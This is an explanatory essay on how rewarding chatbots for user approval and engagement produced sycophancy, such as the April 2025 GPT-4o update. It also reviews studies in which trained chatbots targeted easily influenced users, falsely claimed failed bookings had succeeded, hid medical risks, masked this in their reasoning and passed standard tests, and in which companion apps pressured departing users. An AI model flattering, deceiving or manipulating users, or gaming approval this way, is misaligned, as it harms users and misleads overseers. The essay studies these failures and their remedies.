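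An invented example shows how changes that look safe separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the comparison 1.2 points towards flattery. For a choice between two replies, the KL-penalty formula from the MIT experiments becomes

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the flattering reply's total reward minus the honest reply's, and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. The table assumes the original model flatters 20% of the time.

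| Reward | Gap | Flattery, β = 1 | Flattery, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | −2.0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| With either change | −0.8 | 10% | 2% |
| With both changes | +0.4 | 27% | 45% |

Training with either change alone still makes the model flatter less than it did originally, but training with both makes it flatter more, and harder training increases the flattery further.

### Good test results and an objection

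OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

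*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful of the best on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too lavishly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

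OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Because of what it had seen by Sunday, it edited the system prompt late that night, changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored GG, a version from late March that had also been sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

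### Selecting a model by return visits

A company that tests several models and releases the one that brings the most people back is optimising for return visits, even if the training reward doesn't include them. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single replies.

Suppose that usefulness and flattery equally affect how often people return to a candidate, and that the two qualities vary independently between candidates. Out of five candidates, the one people return to most will then be, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in each quality. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each round of candidates started from the last winner and varied as much as before, five rounds would raise both qualities by about 4 standard deviations.

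Choosing once among five models is only mild optimisation, and it can't select for flattery that none of them shows. But training on thumbs ratings could easily have made some candidates flatter users more than others. The A/B test was a poor check on that training because it also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval should do well on it whether or not it served its users.

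Kleinberg and colleagues' case for trusting return visits assumes that people correctly judge what a visit is worth to them. Flattery can distort that judgement. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise for a bad business plan may decide, after careful thought, to return for more advice. Frequent use is also an uncertain sign of benefit, since the heaviest users in a controlled study by OpenAI and MIT had the worst outcomes on average.

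It is less clear why HH did well in A/B tests and then drew so many complaints. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise may please someone at first and annoy them after a week. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and most others may have kept liking HH. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. A model that makes 99% of users slightly more likely to return will probably win an A/B test even if it feeds the delusions of the other 1%.

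### What is documented and what is inferred

Thumbs ratings may not have been as new to ChatGPT's training as the 2 May account suggests. On 29 April, OpenAI said it already used them to teach its models. Both accounts can be true if earlier models learned from the ratings differently, or if the update added a second reward based on them.

User preferences seem to have shaped GPT-4o before April. In the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in training describe "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The model was so popular that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff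 had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

The table separates the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings were part of the reward | The company's own account |
| Usage data influenced the release decision | The company's account of its A/B tests, and employees on daily returns |
| Choices between pairs of replies trained GPT-4o | People involved in training, speaking to a newspaper |
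| The thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy | The company's early assessment, with no published experiment |
| Session length was part of the reward | None |

Model Behavior complained that HH was too eager to keep talking, but this habit is weak evidence about which reward produced it. A reward for long sessions could have taught it, as could a reward for approval if users like a chatbot that seems interested in them. Selection by return visits could also have reinforced it. Meta's heart reward, however, led to fewer follow-up questions.

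If the thumbs reward caused the problem, the main fault was signal error. Users in the A/B tests liked HH, as a reward model trained on thumbs ratings would predict. The mistake was to treat their approval as proof that the model was better for them.

### Other possible causes

OpenAI staff gave more than one explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, said that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI says its edit to the prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm. This doesn't show that the original prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that came from training. OpenAI later replaced the model itself.

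Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) later provided stronger evidence. In that study, 14 models received messages from invented users, many of whom were wrong about something. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. A profile of a different person had little effect.

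These profiles were synthetic and closely matched to the messages, so ChatGPT's real memory may have a smaller effect. Memory also cannot easily explain why people complained as soon as HH replaced GG, unless the update changed how the model used memory.

A third possibility is that the sycophancy came from written grading criteria. Many developers have an AI model grade replies against such criteria, which requires no user data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for 20 admirable qualities that they expected to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user. After 1,000 steps of training, small models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite qualities. OpenAI had aimed to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive, and criteria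 written for that purpose could have had a similar effect, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

OpenAI could test these explanations by retraining HH without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and comparing the results, but it reports no such experiment in its two posts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They write that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This agrees with OpenAI's account and is probably at least part of the answer. It can't be the whole explanation if the thumbs reward was new in April, because GG was already sycophantic.

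### Whether people prefer agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on people's preferences increases sycophancy. Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if replies that agree with a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than replies that correct it. Under heavy optimisation, the average is not enough to predict the effect, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. Training has little effect on questions where the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer.

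The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of N drafts (best-of-N selection), increasing N led to more sycophancy on those questions and less on the rest.

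Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a particularly risky reward, since the person who rates the reply is nearly always the person who asked.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found mixed support when they compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in the second dataset, from crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user, and 1.5 in the third, from annotators in five countries. People often favoured agreement most when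 the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in the third dataset.

The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally prefer flattery. Even so, a weak preference can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, which implies a reward gap of about 0.36 points. By the formula above, training with β = 5 would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by six, raising a 10% chance to 40%. This calculation assumes that the replies differ only in agreeableness, and β = 5 is arbitrary, so the result isn't an estimate for ChatGPT.

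Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the two-reply example, a penalty of 0.4 points would return flattery to the original 20%. But the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

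### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. If OpenAI had followed this policy in April, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped the release of HH.

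OpenAI has been vaguer about the reward. In April, it said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and by August it said it had changed how it used feedback. It did not say it had stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

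In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, posted on 4 August 2025, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Bing's engineers took a similar view when they switched from counting queries to counting sessions per user. This approach is less reassuring for ChatGPT, because daily returns were one of the measures on which HH had won.

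Return visits soon became more important to the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Usage had been flat since the summer, according to Platformer. Fortune (2025) reported that in early December Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The company still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A growth target gives managers a reason to prefer the candidate model that brings more people back, though none of these reports shows that OpenAI put return visits into a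 reward.

### How OpenAI tests newer models

OpenAI began measuring sycophancy directly in live tests, which it had not done for HH. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. In preliminary A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. GPT-4o stayed available until 13 February 2026, when it still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

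In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance, which checks whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Later versions of the test use simulated users who hold long conversations and pressure the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, gives results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the company's rules in 96.1% of its replies on this test, down from 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not consider that drop statistically significant, but it did consider a fall from 96.7% to 90.1% on self-harm significant. It released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies of either kind.

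OpenAI again had a warning from one kind of test and a good result from live users. This time the live experiment tested for the harmful behaviour itself, which is much better evidence than whether people liked the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next major model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests of emotional reliance and self-harm, and made fewer false claims about its own work in programming tasks. These tests don't replace a direct test of sycophancy, because a model can pass all of them and still tell someone that a bad business plan is brilliant.

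## Training on simulated users who can be influenced

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or experiment on its users, but they can simulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of replies that would harm them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The chatbots learned to recognise those users and treat them differently.

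### Four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 conversation openings for the study, covering 28 scenarios in four settings. The chatbot in the main experiments was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to act on a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encourage the urge |
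| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

### How approval became training data

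A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if it gave a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 3, the score was 6. The researchers used Llama 3 8B for the ratings in three of the settings, and GPT-4o mini in the advice setting because Llama's behaviour there was not realistic enough.

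In each round, the researchers ranked the conversations by score, labeled the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. Each scenario had 160 conversations, which gave about ten good examples and ten bad ones. This imitated real users, who rate few replies. The simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally.

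The researchers then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labeled good more probable and replies labeled bad less probable. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Training used the users' ratings directly as the reward, without a reward model, so the harm came from signal error rather than reward model error.

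### What the chatbots learned

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. This surprised the researchers, because the method can reinforce only replies the model writes, and safety training had made harmful ones rare.

Some behaviors carried over to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice also claimed in the booking setting that failed bookings had succeeded.

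After training, Williams and colleagues also had the chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although the chatbots had never written out reasoning during training. In one extreme test, according to the notes about the user, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill him. The chatbot advised him against taking it in only one of 20 replies. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Regardless, a developer who searches it for signs of bad intent could miss this problem, because the text mostly expresses concern for the user.

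### Two users in a hundred

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. This is fairly realistic for bookings, since no user can see that the tool has failed, but unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into an easily influenced group that approved of encouragement and an independent group that preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might store, including character traits that hinted at the user's group.

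When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained chatbot still encouraged their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It harmed the easily influenced users about as often as when they made up a much larger share of all users.

In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of such users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. In a log of a million conversations, 2% is 20,000 examples. Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can also give a small group more influence. If a developer ranks all conversations together and the easily influenced users give the highest ratings, that 2% of users supplies almost a third of the top sixteenth of conversations.

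The chatbot also has to be able to tell the groups apart. The researchers tested other clues in populations where half the users were easily influenced:

- **Favourite colour:** the notes linked one group with red and the other with blue. The chatbot learned to target users faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because that word made it more careful at first.
- **Subtle differences in the first message:** the chatbot had trouble telling the groups apart from one message but not from two.
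- **Identical openings:** the chatbot could learn about the user only from their response to its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with others.

The last result might not hold in a population with few such users. Suppose a harmful reply gains G rating points with an easily influenced user and loses L points with anyone else. If p is the chance that the user is easily influenced, the harmful reply pays when

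p × G > (1 − p) × L

With G = 3 and L = 6, p must be above two-thirds. In the test with identical openings, 79% of the harmful conversations were with easily influenced users, so training would reward the behaviour. If only 2% of users were easily influenced and the chatbot made mistakes at the same rates, that share would fall to 7%, and training would discourage the behaviour. Targeting a small minority therefore requires much clearer clues about who is easily influenced. The notes in the 2% experiment provided such clues, and a real chatbot's memory or a long conversation might too.

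### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If a chatbot harms 2% of its users, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harm. An A/B test can also miss the harm, as with the April 2025 ChatGPT update, because the harmed users are pleased and raise the average rating.

Standard tests are also weak because their prompts don't describe the user. Williams and colleagues ran three such tests. The first measures how much a chatbot's accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its opinion of a piece of work depends on whether the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

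| Chatbot | Answers | Opinions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users easily influenced | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% easily influenced | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on every test. The booking chatbot, which had learned to deceive its users, scored the same as before. A better test would add descriptions of different kinds of users to the prompts. In a reply below the post, someone guesses that this would make the chatbots look much worse, but the published tests did not include such descriptions.

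### Which remedies helped

The researchers first mixed in safety data, public examples of good and bad replies. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the chatbots were nearly as harmful as without them. Yet the therapy chatbot trained this way scored better than the original model on all three tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

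Filtering the conversations before each round of training worked better. GPT-4o mini read them and removed any it judged harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point harm scale and a strict cut-off, and one that used some of the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of two versions did not add up when they were combined.

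Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most harmful replies, and by the end of training it was removing almost all conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think this happened because, among the replies that passed, slightly more indulgent ones got higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from them. If so, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because training on the acceptable ones can still make a chatbot harmful.

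In the booking setting, filtering backfired. It stopped the chatbot from making false claims of success, which users would eventually have discovered, but the chatbot learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user wanted to go. The filter let most of these replies through, even though the researchers' instructions to the filter said that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding those errors was deceptive.

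After training, the same filter could still block most harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings before users saw them. If it removed nearly every reply, the chatbot would be unusable, but the developer could at least treat a rising removal rate as a sign to stop training.

### When changing the user pays

A chatbot can earn approval by giving users what they already want or by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the second possibility. Standard methods assume that a user's preferences stay fixed. In the paper's model, the system's actions can change the user's preferences, beliefs or emotions, and so change how the user judges later actions.

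Their example is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Leaving him alone earns zero. Over n steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time earns

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Conspiracy theories, as Bob rates them at the time | Conspiracy theories, as the original Bob would rate them |
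|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | −1,000 |

From the third step on, the policy of changing Bob earns the most approval. Changing him loses some approval once but gains more repeatedly, so the net gain grows with the length of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed user's long-run average ratings are higher than the unchanged user's could be, changing the user is the best policy over a long enough period.

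The same reasoning applies to a chatbot rewarded for the total positive sentiment or number of messages in a conversation. It could gain by making a user dependent on its praise, even if that lowered its reward for the first few replies. Rewarding each reply separately weakens this incentive because the reward leaves out the later benefits. Discounting later rewards also weakens it. If each step counts half as much as the one before, changing Bob never yields more reward than leaving him alone.

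A short horizon isn't a complete solution, however. Users rate a reply after reading it, so if it changes their minds immediately, their rating already reflects the change. A reply can also affect mood immediately, which may be how provocative messages from BlenderBot drew responses. A short horizon can also make things worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid.

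It is also hard to say which changes in users are bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman, Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to push her to exercise but is glad of it once she has more energy. The numbers in her example are the same as in Bob's, yet many people would approve of influencing her but not him. Asking what the user would want if they knew the facts helps with Bob, whose new beliefs are false, but less with Diana, who may know all the facts and still want to be left alone.

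Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system that can change its user, and all have drawbacks. For example, a therapy chatbot that judges everything by the user's original preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy ideas that the user would otherwise have outgrown. Permitting only influence that every version of the user would prefer to inaction is much safer, but the system then can't do anything in cases such as Bob's and Diana's.

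### How much the chatbot experiments support the theory

The experiments by Williams and colleagues are weaker evidence for this long-term incentive than they may seem. In the therapy and politics conversations, the chatbot replied only once, so it could not earn better ratings later by changing the user. Instead, it identified users who would already approve of a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues classify their results as exploiting flaws in users' feedback, not as changing users in a lasting way.

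The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. The chatbot's first reply could persuade the user to take a risk, and the researchers designed the simulation so that users who took it had a good experience and often gave higher ratings afterwards. But these conversations had only two turns. With conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The incentive to change users over a long conversation follows from the mathematics, but these experiments do not show a chatbot learning to do it.

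### The objection that none of the users were real

A language model wrote the users' messages and ratings, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. In the booking scenarios, the tool always failed. Most of the results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest chatbots in use. The researchers instructed a model to imitate easily influenced users, so the study can't show how many real people are easily influenced.

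Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how common it is. It can emerge even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies. They consider such a minority plausible because people like validation, judge replies before the consequences arrive and often can't see what a chatbot did. Repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real people would also be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

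Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in repeat experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, but much larger models could be better both at resisting such training and at identifying which users can be influenced.

The reply is convincing but limited. If a minority of users reward harmful responses and the chatbot can identify them, training gives it an incentive to treat them differently, whether the users are real or simulated. It is still unclear how often real users reward responses that harm them, and how clearly those users reveal themselves.

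### Later tests with audiences and real people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played twenty audience members, who each chose between two versions of a message, and the models learned to imitate the version the majority chose. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. This is mild optimisation, since each choice was between only two versions.

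Audiences preferred the trained models' messages in nearly every comparison, up to 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The middle columns show the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method. The last two columns show the average relative change across both models and methods, one for the original audience and one for an audience described only by traits such as age and income.

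| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Original audience | Second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 | +71.1% | +9.2% |

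The abstract emphasises relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts. That increase is substantial, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell, and Llama's reported 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches in 1,024. El and Zou measured variation by repeating the check three times without retraining the models, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The results also depended on which of the two audiences was used, and only populism and misrepresentation rose clearly with both.

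El and Zou then asked real people to choose between sales pitches from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This supports using simulations to estimate average preferences, at least in a low-stakes task. It does not show that people were persuaded by dishonesty, because only a few more pitches contained misrepresentations after training. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback might cause less harm, since people can use outside knowledge to spot and penalise invented facts. That protection is weakest where users can't check, as with a hidden booking error.

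Rewarding persuasion directly seems to have a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using only the change in a listener's beliefs as the reward. After training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made more than four times as many fabrications per game. This training explicitly rewards changing the listener, whereas training on approval or session length does so only when the changed user approves more or stays longer.

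*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India as they discussed public policy, finance and health with a model. It measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Tests of chatbots trained on user approval need the same distinction, because harmful replies may not persuade anyone, and people can be persuaded by replies that a judge would not flag. The experiments evaluated models' ability and tendency to manipulate but did not test the effect of training them on approval.

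## Whether long use and approval of chatbots reflect what users want

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, so their results don't show how often real people reward such replies. Several studies have compared how long real people use a chatbot, or how highly they rate it, with how they fare and what they say they want.

### Heavy use and loneliness

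*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

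People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and they socialised less, even after accounting for differences in their earlier scores. The link is modest. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of −0.22 between total time and the change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Even a modest link in this direction counts against using time as a sign of benefit.

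The researchers did not randomise how many minutes people spent, so heavy use may be an effect of loneliness as well as a cause. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for people's starting scores doesn't solve the problem, because their lives can change during the month. Suppose that each daily minute with a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.01 points. Most people chat for five minutes a day, but some go through a break-up in the second week, which raises their loneliness by 0.5 points and their chatting to 15 minutes a day. They end the month 0.35 points lonelier, while the others end it 0.05 points less lonely. Heavy use would then be correlated with loneliness, even though chatting reduced it.

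The trial contains one clear case of an association that faded when people could not choose between voice and text. Among ChatGPT's ordinary users, most kinds of emotional content were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When voice was assigned at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. People who wanted such conversations had apparently been choosing voice.

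The version people were assigned affected how long they used the chatbot. Those given the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use is harmful, a version that lengthens use should leave people worse off on average, other things being equal. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded among heavier users. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted the comparison for time spent, which removes any effect of longer use, and voice may help or harm people in other ways.

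The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety researchers had suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months. The study did leave cause and effect uncertain, but break reminders would have been a good way to settle the question. If a random half of heavy users got reminders and used ChatGPT less as a result, a later questionnaire could show whether they were better off than the other half.

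Other studies of companionship have mixed results. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among active users of companion chatbots, although those who used them more had smaller social networks. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The control group's loneliness also fell, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers made participants feel cared for.

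These results are compatible with those from the OpenAI and MIT trial. A short daily conversation may help people on average, while those who choose to talk for much longer are often people whose lives are going badly. If so, time spent is partly a sign of need, and a reward model that predicts long sessions will do so partly by detecting signs of loneliness.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Session length also includes time that users did not mean to spend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when people tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving. In each of three sets of chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% contained a goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

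The researchers first checked how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each response to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59% of responses from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in responses from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness.

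This audit doesn't show that training for engagement caused the pleading. Chai, whose labelling rule would favour pleading, had the lowest rate of the five. Characters in romantic fiction often beg each other to stay, and a model could learn to do the same from such text without any reward for long sessions.

The experiments are better evidence of how pleading affects users. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange rather than taking part in one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit the app.

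| Reply to the goodbye | Further seconds | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the difference can be attributed to them. The most effective reply, which hinted that there was more to say, added 82 seconds, or about 9% of a 15-minute session.

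Enjoyment does not explain the extra time. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but it did not change how enjoyable people expected the rest of the conversation to be. With the other replies, people who felt angrier tended to write more, though not to stay longer. The evidence that anger played a part is weaker because the researchers could randomise the replies but not the feelings. They also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

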